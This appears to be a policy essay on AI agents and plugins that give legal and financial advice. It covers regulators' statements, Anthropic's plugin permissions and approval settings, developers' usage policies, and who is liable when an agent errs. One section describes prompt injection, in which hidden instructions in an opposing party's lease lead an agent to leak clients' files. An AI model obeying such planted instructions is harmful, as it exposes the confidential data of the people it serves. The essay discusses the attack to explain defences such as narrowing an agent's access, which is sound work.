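In the third version, the agent sells part of the share fund and buys the bond fund. In the United States, a company that carries out trades for other people as a business generally has to register as a broker. An AI company can try to avoid registering by having its agent send the order to the saver's existing broker. *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten brokers had connected AI agents to live client accounts by July 2026.

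The broker may accept little responsibility for what the agent decides. In June 2026, seven members of Congress wrote to the SEC about brokers' disclaimers, some of which state that the broker does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). American brokers must act in an ordinary customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. If an outside agent chose the trade, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. A saver could then use a registered broker and still have no licensed firm answerable for the choice of fund. The members asked the SEC whether using an outside agent changes the broker's duties, and when the agent's developer would have to register.

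The FCA has also been firmest about the third version. In November 2026 it warned that agents which move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions may need authorisation, and that a company can't avoid this by calling itself a technology provider (Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). The company has to work out which of its agent's activities the law covers, and the answer can change when it adds a feature.

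### The same plugin in an office and at home

A registered adviser who uses Anthropic's wealth-management plugin owes the client the same duties as before. The FCA likewise holds authorised firms and their senior managers responsible for the AI they use, whether they built or bought it, and expects them to understand how much autonomy it has (Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

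These duties protect clients only if the adviser checks the agent's work. An adviser with 200 clients could get 200 rebalancing recommendations in a morning, and spending ten minutes on each would take more than 33 hours. The adviser will be tempted to skim, as a lawyer is with a polished draft.

A saver who installs the plugin at home gets the same instructions without the adviser. Nobody has a professional duty to ask about a spouse's pension or a planned house purchase, which may not appear in the connected accounts. Many savers don't realise they lack this protection. EconoTimes reports that in an FCA survey of adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In a larger survey, only 40% knew they would have no formal route to recourse after advice from a general-purpose tool.

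Some financial firms now offer their own apps inside ChatGPT, which blurs the distinction further. *The Mills Review* (2026), a review of AI in consumer finance led by Sheldon Mills for the FCA, warns that users of such apps may not know whether the financial firm, the AI company or someone else is responsible when something goes wrong.

### Regulators' statements on agents

American regulators have mostly asked questions about AI agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, first discussed the risks of agents in its December 2025 annual report. It reminded firms that their existing obligations still apply, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In January 2026 a senior official described how brokers were starting to use agents and invited them to share their approaches (InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic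 AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026)).

In February, Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division responsible for investment advisers, said that liability concerns were slowing the use of AI but "should not be insurmountable" (Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications*, 2026). He also listed questions that the SEC might have to answer about a model, including "Would it require registration as an investment adviser?" (Mondaq's *SEC director encourages AI innovation and industry dialogue*). If he was still asking this, AI companies could not have been sure whether their models required registration.

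The FCA has said much more, though it wants to rely on existing law. Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, said in October that it would not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). That month the FCA also asked providers of general AI tools for clear and consistent disclaimers. Disclaimers might correct the belief that AI advice is regulated, but they would not improve unsuitable advice.

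In its November statement, the FCA also told authorised firms to prepare for customers' agents. As Albu reports, a bank should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether to accept payments ordered by an agent. Consent is difficult because an agent may make thousands of small decisions after the customer has agreed once. Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models outside its remit within three to six months, looking at how people use them for pensions, savings and debt.

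### How good the advice is

Benchmarks based on financial analysts' work are a poor measure of how well AI agents advise savers, because a saver needs an answer that is correct and suits their income, debts, plans and tolerance for losses.

*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) tested this second requirement by asking 32 models to design portfolios for 64 invented investors. The models generally matched each portfolio's risk to the investor, and the portfolios' historical performance would have been about as good as that of professionally managed ones. Past performance is weak evidence, because a model may have learned during training which investments did well. The models also received a complete profile of each investor, whereas a real saver may forget to mention a debt.

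In November 2025, the British consumer group Which? tested the accuracy of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health and other consumer matters. The best scored 71%. One question deliberately misstated the annual limit for a tax-free savings account as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the limit. Newer models may well catch it, but the example is still useful because people often base questions on false beliefs that a good adviser would correct.

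Debt advisers told Mills about clients who had first asked a general AI tool and received incorrect information. The advisers then had to guide these clients back to safer options, which can be hard because people often keep believing a false claim after someone corrects it. Mills gives no figures, and advisers mostly meet people for whom something went wrong, so this evidence can't show how common bad advice is.

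### Conflicts a saver can't see

An AI company could earn a fee when its agent sends a saver to a particular pension provider. Freshfields notes that AI companies outside the FCA's remit may make money from financial help through referrals, commissions and partnerships. Mills warns that an agent that seems neutral could be designed to increase sales, for example by discouraging users from switching or playing down what an insurance policy excludes.

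Small differences in fees can cost a saver a lot. Suppose a saver puts £100,000 into one of two funds that hold the same shares and grow by 5% a year before charges. One charges 0.25% a year and the other 0.75%. After 20 years, the saver would have about £23,000 less in the more expensive fund. An agent could recommend that fund without saying anything false, by not mentioning the cheaper one.

A registered American adviser would have to disclose any payment received for the recommendation. Britain's FCA has banned commission on most personal investment advice since 2013. Its rules on targeted support are looser because, according to PwC, it dropped a proposal to make firms disclose how they are paid for the service. An AI company outside these rules still must not deceive its customers, but it might not have to tell them that it was paid.

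In 2023 the SEC proposed that brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive software they use with investors. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, and Foster and Sherman want the agency to return to the issue. But the proposal covered only brokers and advisers, so reviving it unchanged would do little about an AI company registered as neither.

An agent can favour some investments even if nobody pays it to do so. Foster and Sherman point out that a model's training data may contain biased or conflicted information about particular companies and products. Fieberg and colleagues found that some models' portfolios were weighted towards the investor's home country, a common bias among human investors.

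### Many savers, one recommendation

A human adviser who misjudges a fund gives the bad recommendation to perhaps a few hundred clients, whereas an AI company can give it to millions. In a hypothetical case, if an agent told its 10 million users to leave a fund and 1% of them each sold £5,000, the sales would total £500 million. A large fund of easily traded shares could probably pay this out, but a smaller fund that owns office buildings might have to suspend withdrawals.

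Similar advice can be harmless. Millions of people already hold much the same mix of investments through their workplace pension's default fund, which is a reasonable choice for many of them. Similar advice becomes dangerous when it is wrong or when everyone acts on it at the same moment. Agents that can trade without approval make simultaneous action more likely because they remove the delay while each person decides.

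Mills suggests that agents might keep moving customers' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. Customers would earn more at first, but banks that could no longer count on keeping deposits might change their rates or products.

These are still predictions, and neither Mills nor Foster and Sherman describe a market disruption caused by savers' agents. The letter to the SEC includes questions about precautions such as limits on order sizes and approval for each trade. Such limits would reduce the damage from one faulty agent but would do less about a million agents each making a small trade. Regulators would need to look across many firms to spot that pattern, which is one reason Mills wants the FCA to use AI in its supervision.

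### When the alternative is no advice

The best argument for letting AI agents help is that most people get no financial advice. Only 9% of British adults had received advice about pensions or investments in the previous year, and about 23 million were underserved by the markets for advice and guidance, according to FCA figures in 11:FS's *Targeted support is coming but customer decision making has already moved on*. For someone with a £15,000 pension, an adviser's fee may use up much of the benefit. Targeted support may eventually help, but Penningtons' *Rethinking investor engagement* reports that only seven firms had applied to offer it by late March 2026.

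Doing nothing can be less harmful in finance than in law. A tenant who ignores an eviction claim can lose the home, but a saver who does nothing usually stays in the workplace pension's default fund, which often moves into safer investments as retirement approaches. An agent could leave this saver worse off by persuading them to choose their own funds. A person with a large sum in a low-interest account has more to gain from advice, and Mills estimates that British savers hold £300 billion in such accounts.

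The people who lack financial advice may not be the ones who use an agent. In the survey for Mills's review, 45% of consumers saw no benefit in using AI for day-to-day money management, and reluctant consumers tended to be older and poorer. Only 11% of AI users paid for it themselves, so if the best agents are expensive, the people with the least money will probably get the weakest help.

The case for using agents is strongest for explanations and for changes that a saver can easily undo, and much weaker for decisions such as giving up a guaranteed pension. British law generally requires savers to take advice from an authorised adviser before transferring such a pension if it is worth more than £30,000, and an unlicensed agent's recommendation would not meet this requirement.

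Mills also wants the FCA to help develop a public-interest AI service to improve people's ability to manage money. Without referral fees, the operator of such a service would have less reason to steer users. But if the service became popular, any mistake it made would affect many people.

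## Permissions, reviews and approvals for plugins

Plugin controls are meant to stop an agent from opening the wrong file or sending a draft too early. Licensing laws don't prevent these mistakes, since they deal with who may give advice. The controls determine who can publish and install a plugin, what it can read and do, when it must ask a person, and what the system records.

Suppose a lawyer at a firm that uses Claude Cowork finds a promising lease-review plugin by a stranger on a public website.

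### Who may publish a plugin

Anyone can write a plugin and put it online, because a plugin is a folder of text files. Getting one into Anthropic's directories is harder, because Anthropic bans listed software from containing hidden instructions or telling the agent to fetch new instructions from elsewhere. Listed software also may not move money or carry out financial transactions without written permission. That should keep out a plugin that sells a saver's shares, but the saver could still install one from outside the directories.

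Anthropic reviews connectors at two levels. An automatic scan checks each submission against the rules, and the connector then normally appears with a "Community" label. Anthropic selects some of the most useful connectors for a "Verified" label, and reviewers test whether every tool in them works. Anthropic says that verification isn't a security audit and that developers can change their tools afterwards. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools get the same access as any other connector's.

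Plugins for Claude Code get similar treatment. All go through automated screening and some get a stricter human review, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026). The directory's notice, copied in aah-stack's *Claude Code Plugins Directory*, still warns that Anthropic can't verify that a plugin will work as intended or that it won't change.

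Even a thorough review can't make a powerful plugin harmless. OpenClaw's *Security audits*, a guide to an open marketplace for skills, therefore separates the result of an audit from the level of risk. A skill that publishes articles may do what its author promises and still be able to post something damaging from the user's account. The lawyer should ask what harm the lease plugin could do if something went wrong, as well as whether it passed a check.

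### Who may install it

When Anthropic launched plugins in January 2026, it saved them only on each user's computer, so a firm had no central list of what its staff were using. On 24 February, according to Business Today, Anthropic added private marketplaces, through which a company can distribute approved plugins to its staff. These are available on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, so a lawyer with an individual subscription has to decide alone which plugins to use.

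According to Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization*, an administrator can hide a plugin, make it available to install, install it by default, or require it, in which case staff can't remove it. Staff can't edit a plugin that the organisation manages. The firm could therefore have a senior lawyer read the lease plugin, correct it and distribute that version to everyone.

Enterprise customers can also choose different settings for different groups. If someone belongs to two groups with conflicting settings, the more permissive setting applies. For example, a trainee whose department hides a plugin would still get it if another of their groups installs it by default. Anthropic says groups are not meant as a security boundary. To reliably limit a plugin to selected groups, the administrator has to hide it from the whole organisation and then grant those groups access.

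Administrators can also restrict where plugins come from, with a list of approved sources, a list of blocked ones, or both. This would stop the lawyer from adding the stranger's collection of plugins directly from an unapproved online repository. But the lists don't apply to collections that someone added earlier, or to plugins that staff upload as files, so they would not stop the lawyer from downloading the lease plugin and uploading it. To prevent that, the firm would also have to turn off user-created skills, which would stop staff from making useful ones.

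The administrator's inventory lists every plugin in the organisation, including those that staff made. For staff-made plugins, it shows only basic details and who can use them, not the files. An administrator could see that the lease plugin exists but would have to ask the lawyer for a copy to read its instructions to the agent.

Updates need as much attention as the first installation. A company can link its marketplace to an online repository, and changes approved there reach staff automatically unless someone turns this off. Whoever can approve those changes therefore controls the instructions given to agents across the firm. The risk is greater for a required plugin, because a bad update would reach everyone and nobody could remove it. In Claude Code, some parts of a plugin also run as programs on the user's computer, so Anthropic advises administrators to review a plugin's hooks, which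 run automatically, before making the plugin required.

Permissions, reviews and approvals take staff time. Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions* reports that Steve Hasker, chief executive of Thomson Reuters, estimated in February that law and accounting firms were about 18 months away from working practices that matched the tools. Hasker's company sells such tools, but the estimate is plausible for small firms, where the administrator may be a partner with other duties.

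### What it can read and do

On the company plans, an administrator adds a connector and each person then signs in with their own account. The agent can therefore access everything that person can, even when the task needs only a few documents.

The permissions a user grants at sign-in can also be too broad. If a connector doesn't specify which permissions it needs, Claude requests the ones the outside service publishes, which Anthropic says may exceed what the connector needs. Many connectors can change data as well as read it. Dartmouth, an American university, warns its staff that a badly set permission or an unvetted connector could move, alter or leak data without the user fully realising it.

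Companies can limit which internet addresses the agent's code can reach, but these limits don't cover web searches or connectors, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. A firm that blocked every outside address could still leak a file through an email connector, so it has to restrict connectors too.

The agent asks the user for approval before it uses a connector tool that can change something. By default, the user has to approve the tool again for each new task, and only an administrator can let staff approve it permanently. Tools that only read data are exempt if their developer has labelled them as read-only. Most connectors that companies build for themselves lack these labels, so their users have to approve even harmless searches.

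A separate setting controls a mode called "Automatically approve", which reduces how often the agent stops to ask for approval. Staff can switch to it during any task unless an administrator has disabled it. Anthropic is making it the default on Team plans, while most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval. A firm that wants a person to approve each important step should check both settings, since the defaults differ between plans and may change.

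### What the logs record

Security staff can receive a running record of which tools the agent used, which files it opened and what people approved. The record could show that the agent opened another client's folder, or that a lawyer approved an email at 11:40 p.m. It can't show whether the lawyer read the email before approving it, and staff can't use it to recall an email that has already been sent.

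Anthropic warns that this record does not replace the audit logs a company may need for legal compliance. When Cowork runs on a user's computer, the conversation history stays there. Administrators on Enterprise plans can retrieve it but can't delete it centrally. A firm that has promised to delete a client's data when a case ends would therefore need to check individual computers.

### The developers' rules on licensed advice

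None of these controls checks whether a qualified person has reviewed the advice. OpenAI and Anthropic address this in their usage policies, which customers must accept to use the products.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers also can't suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. The October 2025 version, which Nippon cites in its lawsuit, covered any provision of such advice, so the new wording is aimed more clearly at businesses. A start-up that sold tenants an AI eviction adviser with no lawyer involved would break the rule, while a tenant who asked ChatGPT about their own eviction probably would not.

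OpenAI also bans customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as law, insurance and finance. The ban covers submissions, so an agent shouldn't file a tenant's court papers until a person has reviewed them. But the policy doesn't require a licensed reviewer in this case, so the tenant could apparently comply by reading the papers first.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person, licensed if the law requires it, to meaningfully review high-risk advice before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer must be able to change the advice, and the individual must be told that AI helped to produce it. These rules cover advice on someone's legal rights, documents for them to sign or file, and personal recommendations to buy or sell particular investments. An adviser using Anthropic's wealth-management plugin would have to review each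 recommendation to a client and disclose the use of AI.

These requirements don't cover several common uses, including general explanations, internal drafts and business work that doesn't advise or decide about a specific individual, so an ordinary review of a supplier's contract is probably exempt. It is less clear how the rules apply to a saver who installs the wealth-management plugin at home, because the saver is both the user who must arrange a qualified review and the person the review is meant to protect.

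Both companies monitor use and can suspend customers who break the rules. But neither policy describes a technical check that a licensed person has reviewed the advice, and such a check would be hard to build. The software could require a lawyer's name and licence number, but that wouldn't show whether the lawyer had thought about the answer. The companies' biology restrictions, by contrast, can block an answer before the user sees it.

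The review notice in Anthropic's legal plugins is also mostly text. Anthropic describes every output of its newer legal collection as a draft for a lawyer to review, with "explicit gates before anything is filed, sent, or relied on". A gate is a point at which the agent should stop for a lawyer's approval. In Anthropic's *triage-nda* (2026), a skill for sorting confidentiality agreements, the notice is a sentence near the top of the instructions. The agent will probably follow it most of the time, but it cannot prevent the user from relying on the result.

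Users can also remove these safeguards. The guide to the legal collection invites them to edit each skill's steps, gates and output format to suit their firm. This makes sense for a firm whose senior lawyer wants to approve settlement letters but not routine reminders. However, someone without a lawyer could delete the gates in a few minutes. A company can make the gates harder to remove by distributing the plugin through its own marketplace, where staff can't edit it, and by blocking uploads of altered copies.

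Anthropic requires stronger protection when an agent controls dangerous equipment. For example, if an agent dispenses hazardous biological material without a person approving each step, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop the machine, and the machine or a separate controller must enforce the safety limits regardless of the model's output. Anthropic relies on the laboratory to set up these protections. Once they are in place, the limits work even if the agent ignores its instructions, unlike limits written only in a skill.

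### Malicious plugins and hidden instructions

The lease plugin's author could have written instructions that serve someone other than the lawyer. Anthropic's guide to its legal collection warns that "nobody certifies community skills" and that a skill from a stranger can run with access to a lawyer's case files and research accounts. Most lawyers wouldn't install an unknown program on the firm's server, but a skill looks much safer because it is a page of ordinary prose.

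Anthropic offers a plugin that checks legal skills written by third parties before installing them. It looks for hidden content, accepts only approved sources by default, and scans each skill again when it is updated. If the user isn't a lawyer, the plugin refers them to their legal contact instead of letting them override a warning. These checks protect only people who install skills through the plugin.

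Even a safe plugin can read a document that contains malicious instructions. An AI model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, so it may mistake a passage in a document for an instruction from the user. Security researchers call an attempt to exploit this a prompt injection. For the law firm, the document might be a lease from the other side's lawyers, who have an interest in the outcome. A biologist's agent reads papers and database entries from thousands of strangers.

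Anthropic trains its models to resist such attacks and screens content for them, but its Cowork guide describes the remaining risk only as "non-zero". Without a figure, a firm can't estimate how often attacks will succeed. Even a low success rate would not be reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying, as with the biology classifiers.

The guide also advises users not to give Cowork access to files with sensitive information. A lawyer can hardly follow that advice while using a plugin designed to read clients' contracts. The same is true of a drug company whose agent analyses unpublished compounds, or a hospital laboratory that works with patients' data. These users have more to lose than most because a leak can't be reversed. A client loses bargaining power once the other side knows their negotiating limit, and a rival may be able to use a research result before its owner publishes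 it.

The firm's agreement with Anthropic covers only part of this risk. According to Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work*, by default the company doesn't train its models on business customers' content, and its staff can read stored content only if an automated safety system has flagged it. But each connector has its own privacy policy, and Anthropic doesn't control how outside developers handle the data they receive, so the firm also has to check each connector's terms.

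Limiting what an agent can do in one task gives better protection than trying to spot every document with hidden instructions. To leak a client's file, an agent must be able to open it and send information out. An agent reviewing the other side's lease could have access to that lease and the firm's playbook, but no other client's files and no way to send messages. A hidden instruction in the lease could still distort the review, so the lawyer would have to check it, but it could not make the agent expose other clients' secrets.

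### When approval becomes a habit

If an agent does need to send messages or change records, an approval request may be the last chance to stop a mistake. These requests work well when they are rare and the user can see exactly what will happen. A lawyer who sees that a settlement offer is about to go to the wrong address will probably stop it.

Approval requests are less effective when they are frequent. Suppose a lawyer gets 40 a day, works 220 days a year, and only one of those 8,800 requests is harmful. Reading each one for 15 seconds would take ten minutes a day, and after months of harmless requests many people would stop reading them. In the mammography experiment, even experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions, which gives some reason to expect this from careful professionals too.

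Some of Anthropic's settings could encourage the habit. Requiring approval for every unlabelled tool is cautious, but a user may then have to approve a search of the firm's own files as often as an email to an opponent. Companies can reduce the number of requests by labelling their read-only tools correctly. Automatic approval also spares users trivial requests, but an important one may go through without anyone looking at it.

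An approval can also come too late to help. If the agent misread the lease an hour earlier, its request to send comments will still look normal. The user would have to open the document to find the mistake, but can approve the request without doing so.

A firm should therefore reserve approval requests for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending, filing, deleting and paying. Each request should show the full content and the recipient. For the lease review, the firm could leave the email connector off. The lawyer would then attach the comments to an email and send it themselves, which takes a minute and gives them a reason to open the file.

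## Who is liable when specialist advice from an agent causes harm

When a mistake gets past every approval request, the client usually bears the loss first. To recover the loss, the client has to find someone who owed them a duty, broke that duty and can pay. The possible defendants are the model's developer, the plugin's author, the supplier of any data the agent used, the deployer (the firm that put the agent to work for clients) and the user who gave the agent the task.

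### A missed renewal deadline

Suppose a furniture company pays a law firm to review its contracts and list the deadlines in them. Its warehouse contract renews for three years unless the company gives notice. The contract originally required 30 days' notice, but an amendment raised this to 90. A lawyer at the firm runs the review with an agent, a legal plugin and a connector to the firm's contract database. The agent misses the amendment and reports the 30-day deadline. The lawyer passes the list on without checking it, and the company gives notice 60 days before the contract ends, which is too late. It must now pay $60,000 a year for space it could have rented elsewhere for $40,000, so it loses $60,000 over three years.

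The law firm is the obvious defendant. It accepted the company as a client, so it owed the company competent work, whether a trainee or an agent did the reading. It chose the tool and could have opened the amendment. The lawyer who ran the agent may be personally liable too, but the firm is normally liable for its employees' mistakes and is more likely to be able to pay.

The developer controlled how the model was trained and could have tested how often it overlooks amendments, but it had no way to check this contract and never dealt with the furniture company. The plugin's author controlled the instructions, and the error began with them if they told the agent to read only the main agreement. The author might be a large AI company, a stranger who gave the plugin away, or a senior lawyer at the firm who rewrote it, in which case the firm itself would be at fault. The database company would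 be at fault if its connector returned an old copy of the file without the amendment.

Who is to blame therefore depends on why the agent missed the amendment, and its activity record may be the best evidence. If the record shows that the agent opened the amendment, the model probably misread it. If the agent never opened it, the cause could be the skill, the connector or a permission the firm had set. A firm that doesn't keep these records will struggle to recover any of the loss from others.

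If the furniture company had used the plugin without a lawyer, it would be both deployer and user, and there would be no professional to sue. The plugin's advice to have a lawyer review the output would also count against the company. A saver who follows an agent's pension recommendation at home has the same problem.

### What the company would have to prove

A claimant can use more than one legal route at once. The details vary between countries and US states, but the main requirements are similar.

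| Route | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty for the furniture company |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to the claimant, which caused the loss | Only the law firm promised it anything |
| Professional negligence | A professional took the claimant on as a client and did work that a competent professional would not have done, which caused the loss | It must show that it would have left the warehouse if it had known the real deadline |
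| Ordinary negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused foreseeable harm | The developer and plugin author probably had no duty to protect it from a purely financial loss |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The defendant carelessly made a false statement, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost by it | The statement came to it from the law firm, not the developer |
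| Product liability | A defective product caused injury or damaged property | It lost only money |

The professional negligence claim against the law firm is strong, but if the company's managers had planned to stay in the warehouse anyway, the mistake caused the company no loss.

Courts look at expert opinion, safety laws and usual industry practice to decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, according to Lawfare. The professional guidance that lawyers should review an agent's work would therefore help the company, even though the guidance was written for disciplinary purposes. Developers have fewer settled standards, so a developer's carelessness is harder to prove.

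In product liability cases, a "malfunction doctrine" sometimes lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, without proof of exactly what went wrong. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests allowing the same kind of inference in negligence cases against AI developers when a model does something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect. This might cover an agent that deleted a client's files for no reason, but probably not one that missed an amendment, because careful human lawyers miss them too.

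### The airline that blamed its chatbot

An early Canadian case shows how a misrepresentation claim can work against a deployer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the week, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

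In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

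The Air Canada ruling was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned what a company told its own customer about its own prices, which is simpler than a lawyer's reading of someone else's contract. But its reasoning would apply easily to the law firm, which could hardly argue that its agent was responsible for the list of dates. The ruling doesn't help with a claim against the developer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal didn't need any to decide the case.

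### Why lost money is harder to recover than an injury

Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss because the airline had made the statement directly to a customer. A claimant without such a relationship to the defendant usually can't recover that kind of loss through ordinary negligence.

Courts limit these claims mainly because financial losses spread widely. If a careless driver damages a bridge, the driver must pay for the bridge and for any injuries. Thousands of businesses may also lose customers while the bridge is closed, and their combined losses could be far out of proportion to the driver's mistake. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about careless accountants, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Courts also reason that businesses can protect themselves against financial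 loss by contract.

There are exceptions for professionals and for people who supply information knowing that a particular person will rely on it for a particular purpose. Both apply to the law firm. A developer with millions of users would argue that it is in the situation Cardozo described, because it does not know who will rely on which answer. That argument is weaker if the developer sells a tool specifically for reviewing contracts, because it then knows what kind of reliance to expect, though not from whom.

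People who are physically injured don't have to persuade a court that their kind of loss counts. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He still has to prove that OpenAI was at fault and that its chatbot caused the delay. Bad legal or financial advice rarely injures anyone physically, so claims against developers over such advice are some of the weakest, even though errors may be common.

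### How far disclaimers and indemnities reach

A disclaimer in a contract generally binds only the parties who agreed to it. The furniture company never accepted the developer's terms, so the developer could not rely on those terms alone if the company sued. The terms matter much more if the law firm pays its client and then tries to recover the money from the developer.

In their standard business terms, sellers of AI services usually promise little about accuracy, exclude indirect losses and cap what they will pay, often at about a year's fees. If the firm paid $6,000 a year under such a cap, it could recover at most $6,000 of the $60,000. Many plugins are available under open-source licences, which typically provide the files "as is" and disclaim all liability. Data suppliers often disclaim responsibility for missing or outdated records.

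The firm can't easily protect itself in the same way, because American conduct rules generally bar lawyers from limiting their malpractice liability in advance unless a separate lawyer advises the client on that agreement. A firm that deploys an agent is therefore liable to its client in full but can recover very little from the companies that supplied the tools.

Indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses or legal costs, can make this worse. Those AI companies offer to business customers mostly cover copyright claims, which does not help a law firm that has missed a deadline. Some terms also require the customer to indemnify the developer against claims arising from the customer's use. If the furniture company sued the developer, the developer might then require the law firm to cover the resulting losses and legal costs.

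A disclaimer can also work as a warning, which makes it less reasonable for the user to rely on an answer. *The Warning Label*, by scenarica, reports that OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over health advice by pointing out that its terms tell users not to treat ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance. How much a warning helps should depend on how the company sells the product, and a general notice is less convincing on a plugin sold specifically for specialist help. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but didn't give the tribunal a copy, so *Moffatt* leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

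### Whether an AI's answer is a product

If the law treats an AI system as a product, an injured person may be able to sue its maker under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. The person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

American courts have long been reluctant to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. They have been even more reluctant to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on a mushroom guide, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the contents of a book were not a product. But it distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

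In the leading AI decision, from May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that a chatbot app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Megan Garcia had sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google after her teenage son's suicide. The Dispatch compares the ruling with earlier lawsuits in which courts treated the Lyft and Grindr apps as products because the alleged defects were in their design, but refused to treat the story content of the game Mortal Kombat as a product.

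The ruling only let the case continue, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. Other cases are taking a similar approach. In March 2026 a jury found for the plaintiff in a case that applied product liability reasoning to the design of algorithms, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*. The firm calls the verdict a watershed, but cites Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI as an example of a different approach, which treats the AI as a service provider.

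OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In a group of California lawsuits titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", it describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review.

The line between design and content is hard to apply to a missed deadline. The developer would say that the wrong date is content, like the advice in the mushroom guide. The claimant would reply that the design is at fault because it never checks for amendments, and that people use a list of deadlines much as a pilot uses a chart. The claimant has the better argument, but the claim might still fail because the loss is only financial.

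In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must also show that a safer design was feasible. This is difficult for a language model because nobody can trace an answer to a particular line of programming, as the National Law Review points out. It may be easier to show for a plugin. An expert could add one instruction to the plugin's skill, telling it to check for amendments, then run both versions 100 times on the same contracts and compare the results. If the original missed 12 amendments and the revised version missed two, the claimant could show a jury a concrete alternative.

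### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of the liability question by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and its rules apply to products placed on the market after that date. Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

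The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume a defect or its causal link to the harm, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Developers can also be liable for defects caused by their own later updates, which matters for software that changes every few months.

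The directive wouldn't help the furniture company, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. It doesn't cover property or data used only for professional purposes. A saver who lost half a pension to bad advice would get nothing either.

It is also unclear how the directive would treat a plugin, because it covers software but not information as such, and a skill is arguably both. Free software is exempt only if its supplier provides it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a lease-review skill would probably be safe, while an AI company that gives away plugins to attract subscribers probably wouldn't.

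The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants the EU to try again. The withdrawal matters most for legal and financial advice, because the product liability rules don't cover the losses such advice usually causes. People who suffer those losses still depend on each country's ordinary law.

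### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was at fault.

The ban covers almost everyone in the chain. In the warehouse case, the law firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent skipped the amendment on its own. But the developer could still argue that a competent lawyer would have checked the date, and the firm could argue that the plugin was badly written. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the ban as narrow but targeted. The ban removes one defense without creating a new duty, so a claimant who had no case against the developer before the law changed still has no case.

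### Proposals in Congress

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Three members of the House, one of them a Republican, published an outline of the bill in November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would also leave states free to adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

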